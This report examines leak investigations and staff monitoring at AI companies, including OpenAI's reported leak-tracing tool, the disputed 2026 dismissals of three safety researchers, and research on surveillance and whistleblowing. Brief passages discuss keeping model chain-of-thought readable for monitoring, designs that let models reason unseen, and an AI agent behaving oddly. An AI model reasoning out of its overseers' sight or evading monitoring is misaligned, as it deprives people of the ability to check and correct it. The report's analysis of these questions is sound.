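Investigators in the Alfozan case relied on several kinds of evidence. The conference room had no camera when the recorder was planted, but cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it used its own models to study the device and work out who had planted it. On 5 October, footage allegedly showed Alfozan checking behind the television, and security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left unattended.

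According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the complaint also alleges that the engineer used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' locations. It cites a chatbot account linked to his wife, which contained questions about hiding recording equipment. None of this reported evidence came from scanning staff messages on Slack or email, so the case supports the use of cameras and access records more than the routine reading of staff messages.

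### Four ways to look for a leaker

An access log records which account opened a file, channel or door, and when. A company can keep one without reading anyone's messages, but the log can't show what a person did with a document after opening it. It can also record the wrong person, as happened with Ding's badge.

Keyword-flagging software scans messages for listed words or patterns. It needs little computing power to check every message, but it is easy to evade, since a deliberate misspelling may be enough. It also flags innocent uses of the listed words.

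In a device inspection, an investigator searches a laptop or phone. The search can uncover messages that never passed through the company's systems, which is why OpenAI's examination of personal phones matters in the disputed dismissals of 2026. It can also expose family photographs, medical appointments and conversations with a lawyer.

Language models can search messages by meaning. If a leaked story concerns a delayed model, a keyword search for the model's name will miss a message that calls it "the thing we demoed on Tuesday", but a language model might find it. An employer could use the same ability to search for attitudes. In April 2025 Reuters cited Trump officials as saying that Elon Musk's government cost-cutting team was using the chatbot Grok to scan staff communications at the US Environmental Protection Agency for hostility to Trump or Musk. The agency denied it, according to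 *Anonymous Sources*, a list of cases compiled by AIWI, a group that advises AI insiders.

### OpenAI's leak-tracing tool

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was using a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, it works roughly like this:

1. A news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, and the security team gives the text to the tool.
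2. The tool, which has access to internal documents and to employees' Slack messages and email, looks for the information in the story.
3. It identifies files or channels that contain that information.
4. It shows who had access to them, and so suggests possible sources.

Suppose a news story contains two facts, one from a Slack channel with 25 members and the other from a document that 40 people could open. If only eight people had access to both, an investigator would probably start with those eight. This would be a mistake if the reporter had two sources, or if somebody in the channel had mentioned the first fact over lunch. Comparing access in this way identifies people who could have leaked, but investigators need other evidence to establish who did.

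The public evidence for the tool is thin. The original report, Palazzolo's *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, attributes it to one unnamed source. The Decoder added that it was unclear whether OpenAI had caught anyone this way. It also noted that OpenAI engineers had recently described an internal data-analysis agent that can draw on Slack messages and Google Docs, and that could be used to find leakers. The agent's existence makes the report more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

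Later retellings can make the evidence look stronger than it is. AIWI notes in its entry for the case that there is a single anonymous source, but in the introduction to the same list it states as fact that OpenAI built the tool when it sought to identify a leaker. Both rest on that source's account, which does not say who authorises a search, whether the tool can read private direct messages, or what happens to the people whose names appear in the results.

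If the description is right, the tool is likely to find some whistleblowers. AIWI tracked 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure at AI companies between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of which concerned safety. Most of the disclosures it lists reached the public through the press. In one, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety tests from months to days. A search that starts from a news story would treat those eight the same as someone who had leaked a product launch, so the people reading the results would have to make any distinction.

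### Microsoft's email filter and its contact with the FBI

The evidence is better for Microsoft, which confirmed part of what it did. In 2025 an employee group called No Azure for Apartheid was campaigning against Microsoft's sales of cloud and AI services to the Israeli military. That May, staff noticed that emails containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" or "genocide" were arriving hours late or not at all. Employees sent test messages to find out which words caused the problem. The Intercept (2025) reported that emails with "Palestinian", with a misspelt "Palestine" or with "Israel" went through.

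Microsoft said it was trying to reduce unsolicited mass email. A spokesperson told Nolan (*Microsoft is reducing ‘politically focused emails’*, 2025) that people had sent political messages to tens of thousands of employees over a couple of days, and that the company already had a forum for staff who had opted in to such discussions. The protest group called the email filter censorship.

An employer can reasonably limit unsolicited messages to tens of thousands of people, but it could do so by restricting the number of recipients, whatever the subject. The Intercept reported that Microsoft's filter affected every email mentioning Palestine. TRT World's *Microsoft accused of censoring emails mentioning Palestine* reports that, according to the protest group, the filter caught even messages to a single recipient, including reports of discrimination to human resources. If so, a measure against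 mass email was also obstructing internal reports.

In August 2025, Day and Ford's broader account for Bloomberg, *Microsoft asked FBI for help tracking Palestinian protests*, cited employees and documents. It reported that Microsoft had flagged internal emails containing words like "Gaza", deleted some internal posts about the protests and asked the FBI for intelligence on protests that might target the company. The flagging may have come from the same filter that staff noticed in May.

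The request to the FBI followed protests in April that interrupted Microsoft's 50th-anniversary event. A Microsoft director of investigations wrote that one former employee, Hossam Nasr, had been "quite active in his posts targeting Microsoft", and that the company had identified a handful of employees involved in the demonstrations, including a young adult child of one of them. Nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that Microsoft gave the FBI any staff messages. The FBI's Seattle office declined to discuss any contact with the company, but said it respected peaceful protest and focused on crime and national security.

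Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said staff were welcome to discuss the issue internally but that the company would not tolerate disruption. He distinguished employee groups, with whom executives were still talking, from the people police had arrested at its headquarters that month. Most of those arrested had never worked at Microsoft, and he called them "a matter for law enforcement". Microsoft did not treat every critic as a threat, since it had reinstated two employees it suspended for sending mass emails about Israel.

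Microsoft monitored staff partly for security, because protesters had disrupted events and the company was about to host a large conference. But it was also using monitoring in a political dispute with its own staff, and Bloomberg's account describes nobody stealing model weights or selling secrets. The company flagged the words that staff needed to use when arguing about the subject.

### Why most flagged staff would be innocent

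Even an accurate tool will mostly flag innocent people when it searches a large company for one leaker. At a company with 3,000 staff, about the size of OpenAI in mid-2025, a tool that catches 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag about 60 innocent people. Both percentages are assumptions, since the reports on OpenAI's tool give no error rates.

Of the 2,999 people who leaked nothing, the tool flags 2%, or about 60. It has a 90% chance of flagging the leaker. The chance that a flagged person is the leaker is therefore 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 60), or about 1.5%.

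Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, one of them a leaker, and its monitoring tool catches 90% of leakers but also flags about 60 innocent people. A flag then raises the chance that a person is guilty from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 68, not to 90%. If the company reads the private messages of everyone flagged, it will read those of about 60 innocent people to find one leaker, and it may still miss the leaker.

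Access records can narrow the search before anyone runs the tool. If only 40 people could open the leaked document, and the leaker is one of them, the tool will wrongly flag an average of 2% of the other 39, or about 0.8 people.

| People who could open the document | Innocent people flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is the leaker |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 6 | 13% |
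| 40 | 0.8 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 83% |

Even in the group of ten, about one in six flagged people is innocent. The table also assumes that the leaker is in the group. If there is a 20% chance that the leak came from someone outside it, perhaps someone who saw a screenshot, the chance that a person flagged in the group of 40 is the leaker falls from 54% to 48%.

The flag must also be based on something other than access. If a tool flags people because they could open a document, a log showing that they could open it doesn't corroborate the flag, because it records the same fact.

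Loose access makes the problem worse, because when a leaked fact was in a channel open to all staff, the company can't use the access log to rule anyone out. That puts it back in the top row of the table. The restrictions that OpenAI's staff had asked for would therefore protect innocent employees from suspicion as well as keep secrets safe.

The 2% rate is also an average, and the rate would probably differ between staff. Someone who discusses risks widely will belong to more channels, open more incident reports and use more of the phrases that appear in a news story about safety. Suppose 100 of the innocent staff are like this and the tool flags 20% of them, compared with 1.4% of the rest. It still flags about 60 innocent people, but 20 of them come from a group that makes up 3% of the company. Each member of that group is about 14 times as likely to be flagged as other innocent staff.

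People who worry about safety may be more likely to leak a safety story, and if so, investigators would be justified in giving them some extra attention. But the 20 people in the example have leaked nothing and have only talked to colleagues about a danger.

If the tool runs after each of ten news stories and its errors are random, it will flag about 550 innocent employees at least once. If its errors instead depend on how widely people talk, it will flag the same few people repeatedly. An investigator could easily mistake five flags against one researcher for strong evidence, when all five might have the same innocent cause.

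## What is known about the disputed dismissals at OpenAI?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Its security staff had been looking for the source of a leak and had inspected the researchers' personal phones. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they shared no secrets and that the company's reasons are a pretext. The two sides agree on much of what happened, but there is too little public evidence to show who is right.

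### The proposal to keep model reasoning readable

The dispute grew out of a technical question about chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. People can read this text for signs that the model is about to misbehave. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that AI companies should preserve this ability. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

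An ordinary model writes one word at a time and reads each word back to choose the next, so it has to put much of any long piece of reasoning into words. Some newer designs would let a model pass internal numbers back to itself instead. It could then reason for longer while writing less, which might make it more capable but would leave less for a person to check.

Staff at several AI companies were discussing such designs in the summer of 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times republished. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

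By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Greenblatt soon had a second reason to talk to OpenAI's staff, because METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, contracted him to help analyse the logs. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

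### From the 1 September story to the dismissals

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he also worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Whatever technique it used, Astra does seem harder to monitor. OpenAI's own paper on the model says so, as Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Korbak had worked on finding the cause.

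Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security investigators then called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some other employees. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had turned on disappearing messages for those chats. OpenAI has not said whether the remaining messages contained any secrets. It is unclear what would have happened to someone who refused to unlock a phone.

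A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 pm and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. The Wall Street Journal broke the news that same day, so the meetings may have taken place slightly earlier. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

Common Dreams reported that OpenAI did not at first identify the researchers, the outside organisation or the information. Its spokesperson said only that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 8 October the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The company replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (full statement in The Indian Express,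 *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) but gave no specifics.

### The two accounts of each dismissal

Each of the three researchers has described what OpenAI told them. OpenAI has mostly spoken about them as a group because, it says, it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

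| | The researcher's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. Talking to METR was his job | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals |
| Mikita Balesni | OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | As for Korbak |
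| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had asked IT to remove the access nearly a year earlier. In September she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem. OpenAI has not said publicly what was |
| All three | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside, and were not the source of the 1 September story | They broke clear policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. Raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it |

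Nobody disputes that Korbak used Signal for work, that Balesni discussed his proposal with an outsider or that Wang could open an executive's email. OpenAI also accepts that the three were critics, and in its statement of 9 October it praised their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both could be right if they are referring to different rules. For example, OpenAI could have had a clear rule against revealing a model's design but no settled rule on which app to use with METR. Permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt may also not have covered everything Balesni told him, and OpenAI and Balesni may have disagreed about which details were sensitive.

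The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside OpenAI. But Korbak was helping METR, which had the company's permission to examine internal records, so he presumably means that he shared nothing he was not allowed to share.

The dispute involves two separate possible leaks, one from a researcher to Greenblatt and one to The Information. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak of confidential information to the news site. Even if this is true, someone at OpenAI may still have told him too much. If OpenAI did find an improper message to Greenblatt, this would not show that he was The Information's source.

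The researchers say they had no reason to leak, because the article undermined their work on an agreement between companies. This makes some sense, since a report that a rival has a powerful new technique gives other companies a reason to copy it. But someone who wanted public pressure on OpenAI might have seen an advantage in the same story, so this argument doesn't prove that they didn't leak.

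Wang's case should be the easiest to check, because the company's IT records could show when she asked for her access to be removed, which emails she opened and how soon she reported the sensitive one. She says the executive's emails appeared in her own inbox and looked no different from hers, which would explain repeated access without any intent to snoop. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes an early OpenAI statement that referred to policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. The word "accessing" fits her case better than the other two cases, though this is an inference.

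Outsiders still don't know who spoke to The Information or what the further breach of trust was. In their letter, the researchers mention a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised this with them. The company's wish to keep employment matters private could explain why it has published no details, but is a weaker explanation for withholding them from the researchers, who say they have received nothing in writing. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them directly.

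### Why it is hard to prove a motive

A dismissed critic can often support a claim of retaliation by finding a colleague who did the same thing, raised no concerns and kept their job. For example, an engineer dismissed for lateness after criticising a release could ask how many other engineers came in late. Korbak has few colleagues to compare himself with, because OpenAI had made him its technical contact for METR, and hardly anyone else would have had the same reason to message METR's contractor.

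His work also makes it hard to classify any one message. A Signal message to Greenblatt about Astra's chain of thought could have been part of the METR investigation, a contribution to the cross-company proposal, a criticism of OpenAI or a leak. A single conversation could easily have included more than one.

It might seem suspicious that a search for a leaker ended with the dismissal of three outspoken safety researchers. How suspicious it is depends on whom an honest search would have found. An outsider might start by thinking that retaliation and a genuine leak inquiry are equally likely. At a company where 5% of staff are outspoken critics, an honest inquiry would identify a critic about 5% of the time. If a retaliating company would dismiss a critic 90% of the time, then learning that a dismissed employee was a critic raises the chance of retaliation from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05), or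 about 95%.

But this inquiry was looking for people who understood Astra's design and talked to Greenblatt, and many of them probably had strong views on safety. If 60% of them were outspoken critics, the same fact raises the chance of retaliation only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. These percentages are assumptions, but they show why the identity of the three is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. It is equally weak evidence that they leaked.

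The timing also does little to show whether the dismissals were a response to the researchers' concerns or to the leaked story, because both were about the same subject and came within the same few weeks.

Once a disappearing message is deleted, neither Korbak nor OpenAI can show whether it was harmless. Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If most researchers there use it, finding it on someone's phone is weak evidence of guilt. An employer could still reasonably want a lasting record of what its staff tell an outside evaluator, especially since Korbak and Greenblatt could already talk on OpenAI's Slack.

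OpenAI might also have found a real breach and punished it more harshly because the people involved had become a nuisance. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. But he has also said that part of him hopes it was "just a badly executed investigation", run by paranoid and tired people after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In that case, OpenAI's leaders might sincerely believe their account, and the researchers might still be innocent.

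The authorisation that Balesni says he received would show what he was allowed to discuss, and the written policies from that summer would show whether the rules were as clear as OpenAI says. The other employees whom investigators questioned may be the best comparison. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated them differently.

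### The dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Beiermeister

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He had earlier warned its board about weak security. According to the Free Press Journal, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

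In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had removed a sensitive detail from the document before sharing it, much as Balesni says he did with his proposal. He also said OpenAI had told him that he was dismissed rather than warned because of his security memo. If he remembers this correctly, it is direct evidence that an internal concern counted against him, whereas the remarks that Korbak and Balesni report were about outside contacts. OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns led to his dismissal, and thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that the details came from Aschenbrenner himself.

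In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed the launch of an "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. She had worried about harm to users and about whether the company could keep the material from teenagers. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

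Beiermeister's case differs from the others because the alleged misconduct was unrelated to her objection to adult mode. An investigator could examine how she treated her colleague without deciding whether she was right about adult mode. With Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni, the conduct OpenAI objected to was closely tied to their work on safety and security.

Several disputed dismissals at one company are limited evidence that it habitually punishes critics, because journalists are much more likely to report the dismissal of a critic than of someone who never objected to anything, and OpenAI has many critics on its staff. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so OpenAI evidently doesn't dismiss everyone who publicly voices concern about the speed of AI research. A fair test would compare how often OpenAI dismisses outspoken employees with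 how often it dismisses others in similar jobs, but it hasn't published those figures.

### The letter from House Democrats

After the first news report, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the three people dismissed had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

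The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside safety group. This defence is slightly awkward, because the researchers deny sharing anything confidential. The term better fits what they did inside the company, where Balesni took his concern about unreadable models to a board member and a senior executive.

The letter also cited a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the lawmakers, executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Casar and his colleagues complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

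The Democrats asked for answers by 13 November, and it is unclear whether OpenAI gave any. They were in the minority and could not compel a response, but they will gain subpoena power when they take control of Congress on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A committee could then demand the investigators' findings and the policies that OpenAI says the researchers broke. A lawsuit by any of the three might bring out the same documents.

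### Fear among the remaining staff

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had said they were now "afraid to talk to third parties" and afraid to raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will not dare to tell auditors what is really going on. OpenAI disagrees with this description. It said in a statement that staff debate safety every day, often very critically, and that it would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes.

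Korbak is reporting what other people told him, and he has an obvious interest in the dispute. But the fear he describes would be a natural response to what OpenAI has disclosed. Employees who know only that the company found a "breach of trust" can't tell what to avoid, so they may stop talking to METR altogether. If they knew that a colleague had been dismissed for sending a model's design to an outsider, for example, they could avoid doing that and still talk to METR. Employees could stop talking to METR even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

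The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to working closely with them. It did not say which apps employees could use or which subjects they had to avoid. Anthropic was more specific that month, telling its staff to share information with METR but withhold some categories, including model architectures. The three had feared that the dismissals might end OpenAI's work with outside organisations, but the company later described a pilot that had placed researchers from METR and Redwood inside it.

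## Does monitoring make people less willing to speak up?

Monitoring probably makes some people less willing to speak up, but the best experiments find small average effects. Most of those experiments were done on ordinary internet users rather than employees. Workplace research suggests that staff also stay quiet for reasons that have little to do with surveillance. No published study appears to measure the effect inside an AI company, so any estimate for frontier developers has to be extrapolated from other settings.

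### Experiments with reminders of surveillance

In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks in 2023. Every three days, participants read a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic such as dating or health. In a random 70% of cases, both mentioned the collection of people's data. For example, one article covered a new abortion ban in US states, and the version that mentioned data collection covered women who were deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban. Participants then rated how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on the topic online.

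The reminders lowered comfort by an average of 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Comfort varied far more between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Reactions to the reminders also varied, from a drop of about half a point to a slight rise. In Granovetter's threshold model, a small average change could still stop a debate if it affected the people who would have spoken first.

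Participants only rated their comfort and did not have to post an opinion. The reminders raised their sense of being watched by just 0.04 points, so some of the drop in comfort may have come from other differences between the articles. People who had seen more reminders in total were not reliably less comfortable sharing opinions, but this is a weak test of whether the effect builds up because most people happened to see a similar number.

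Karpa (2025) tested whether mentioning surveillance or privacy affects people's willingness to answer political questions in Kazakhstan, where they have more reason to fear the state. The 5,025 participants read a reminder of government surveillance, an assurance of privacy, or neither. The reminder lowered the response rate to sensitive questions by about three percentage points, and the assurance had no effect. If AI researchers react in the same way, an employer that has frightened its staff can't expect to reassure them by saying it doesn't read their messages. But people in Kazakhstan may distrust official assurances more than AI researchers distrust assurances from their employers.

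Other experiments have found no effect. Festic and colleagues list one in which teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection did not significantly change how they behaved.

Surveys tend to suggest that people speak more cautiously when they think they are being watched. *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (Slate, 2017) describes a survey that asked more than 1,200 American internet users about hypothetical situations. Notable shares said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain subjects if they knew the government was watching. People often mispredict their own behaviour, so records of what they did are better evidence.

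### Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing National Security Agency (NSA) documents, taken by Edward Snowden, that revealed how widely the US government monitored the internet. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious. He chose 48 articles that matched terrorism keywords on a government list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

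Penney used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views in month t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × (1 after the event, 0 before) + β₃ × (months since the event) + error

Here β₁ is the monthly trend before June 2013, β₂ is the sudden jump or drop, and β₃ is the change in the trend. Penney excluded the article on Hamas from his main results because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic. Views of the other 47 articles immediately dropped by about 694,000 a month, or just under 25%. The trend also changed from a gain of about 41,000 views each month to a loss of about 26,000.

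Total views of English Wikipedia fell by about 15% at the same time. If that drop applied equally to the terrorism articles, surveillance could explain at most about 10 percentage points of their decline. An earlier study found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, and a study based on Bing data found that people's new privacy habits faded quickly.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later used Penney as an expert witness in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the US government hired a statistician to respond. *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013, so the disclosures could not have started their decline. Total views of the 47 articles peaked in April. Salzberg also found no long-term decline when he extended the data to 2018.

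In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney answered that researchers normally add up the data in such studies because the data for individual articles are too erratic. He also argued that Salzberg had highlighted articles such as "Iran" and "Nigeria", which few survey respondents considered sensitive. The four articles that respondents rated most sensitive did fit Penney's theory. But those four were about car bombs, dirty bombs, improvised explosives and ammonium nitrate, which readers might also have looked up because of the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. Penney rejected this explanation after comparing models that placed the break in the trend in different months.

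The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's care but noted that he had counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole, however, covered all platforms. The move to phones could therefore explain part of the difference in the long-term trends, though it would be unlikely to cause a sudden drop in one month.

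The district court dismissed the lawsuit on state-secrets grounds, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*, so the outcome doesn't show which expert was right. Penney's data make a short-lived drop in reading plausible, but are much weaker evidence of a permanent one. They also describe anonymous readers, whose situation is very different from that of an engineer deciding whether to criticise a release on Slack. The engineer has more to lose, because her employer knows her name and can dismiss her.

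### Silence or a move to another channel

People who feel watched may keep talking somewhere else. Festic and colleagues describe a study that found traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, rose strongly after the 2013 NSA disclosures. In a survey of 1,801 American adults, people were more willing to discuss the disclosures in person than on social media.

A survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, also cited in the overview, found no direct effect on expression after a new national security law came into force. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but this fear led them to do more to protect their privacy and to participate more in politics.

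An AI company that starts scanning Slack might similarly see less criticism there while staff complain just as much on Signal. The drop on Slack would not then show that monitoring had silenced them. But warnings would be less likely to reach managers who could act on them, since those managers are less likely to be in the Signal group. Moving to Signal could also make staff look guilty, as the disappearing messages on the OpenAI researchers' phones did.

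### Monitoring at work

Most research on employee monitoring measures outcomes other than dissent. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) found that employees have more positive attitudes when their employer monitors them openly and less invasively. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples to examine job satisfaction, stress, performance and harmful behaviour at work.

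None of these outcomes measures willingness to speak up. An employee can be content with her job and still think it unwise to criticise a release. Telling her what is monitored might even make her more careful, because she would know which channels to avoid.

Both analyses also predate the spread of language-model tools that can search messages by meaning, which are arguably more invasive than keyword filters. If the finding on openness applies to these tools, a company that uses one secretly should expect worse attitudes when staff find out. Many at OpenAI presumably learned of its leak-tracing tool from the news report about it.

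### Unspoken rules about speaking up

Staff may hold back even when nobody is monitoring them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs that people take for granted about when it is risky or inappropriate to speak up at work. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees were reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company. A survey then tested whether other people held the same beliefs, and two more studies developed ways to measure five of them:

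- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

These beliefs were common, and they helped predict silence even after the researchers allowed for other explanations. Only the last belief is plainly about punishment. According to the paper, as quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, people may feel "a sense of inappropriateness", rather than intense fear, about speaking up.

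The belief that people need solid data before they speak up could be especially common at AI companies, because researchers learn to distrust claims without evidence. Early signs of danger are often ambiguous. An engineer who sees an AI agent posting odd messages may want to understand them before she bothers anyone, and by then the agent may have done something worse. Promising not to read her Slack messages would not end her silence, because monitoring did not cause it.

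Senior leaders can also affect whether staff speak. Detert and Treviño (2010), in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, conducted 89 interviews in four units of a large American high-tech company. They chose units that had scored high or low on the company's survey about speaking up. Employees' willingness to speak depended on their immediate supervisor and top management, and also on leaders two to five levels above them.

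The people interviewed resemble AI researchers more than Wikipedia readers do, though the interviews predate Slack. Today an engineer can watch a vice president answer a critic in an open channel, so one dismissive reply could discourage people who have never met the vice president. The interviews can suggest that this happens, but not how often.

### Reports to company hotlines

The largest study of internal reports, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), covers people who did speak up. It uses nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 US public companies. The companies that received more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and paid less in government fines.

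CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier draft, reports that when a company's hotline use was one standard deviation higher, it had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Higher hotline use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

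Perhaps reports help managers fix problems before anybody sues. Or well-run companies may encourage reports and, for other reasons, get sued less. The draft offers some evidence for the second explanation, since companies with weaker corporate governance were less likely to use their hotlines actively. The study can't separate the two explanations because companies weren't randomly assigned to promote their hotlines. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines and so benefits from the result, although this doesn't make the result wrong.

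The finding applies only loosely to AI safety. Human-resources matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports, workplace safety 8.1% and accounting 0.7%. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may not be able to point to a broken rule. Lawsuits would also be a poor measure of whether her report helped, because the model might not have led to one even if the company had released it unfixed.

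### Why few reports can mean few problems or much fear

The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems staff notice and what share of them they report. If staff notice 10 problems and report 80% of them, the company gets eight reports. If they notice 40 and report only 20%, it also gets eight. An executive who sees only the total cannot tell whether the company has few problems or its staff are afraid to report them.

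Many leadership teams nevertheless aim for no reports at all, according to compliance officers cited by the hotline researchers (NAVEX Global, 2018). A company can easily achieve this by not telling staff that the hotline exists or by making them uncomfortable about using it.

When staff report few problems, there may be few to report, or staff may be afraid to report them. One way to find out which is to search for problems independently. Suppose staff reported 10 problems last year, and an audit then finds 20, of which staff had already reported five. This suggests that staff report about a quarter of the problems they could report. If so, there were about 40 problems in all. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

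The audit must be about as likely to find an unreported problem as a reported one. If auditors mostly find obvious problems, which staff also tend to report, the company will overestimate its reporting rate. The sample here is also small, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 49%. The auditors would also need to ask whether anyone had noticed the 15 unreported problems, since staff can't report what they haven't seen.

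A company could also work back from each serious incident, asking who saw an early sign, whom they told and why they told nobody else. In the Hugging Face case, some OpenAI staff had seen signs of the problem in May, so a lack of warnings to senior leaders was not evidence that all was well.

An anonymous survey could ask employees whether they had seen a problem, whether they had reported it and, if not, why. But employees who are afraid to speak up might skip these questions if their employer runs the survey, just as Karpa's participants skipped sensitive questions after a reminder of surveillance. An outside organisation could run the survey instead and publish how many people skipped each question.

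### What a retaliation rate leaves out

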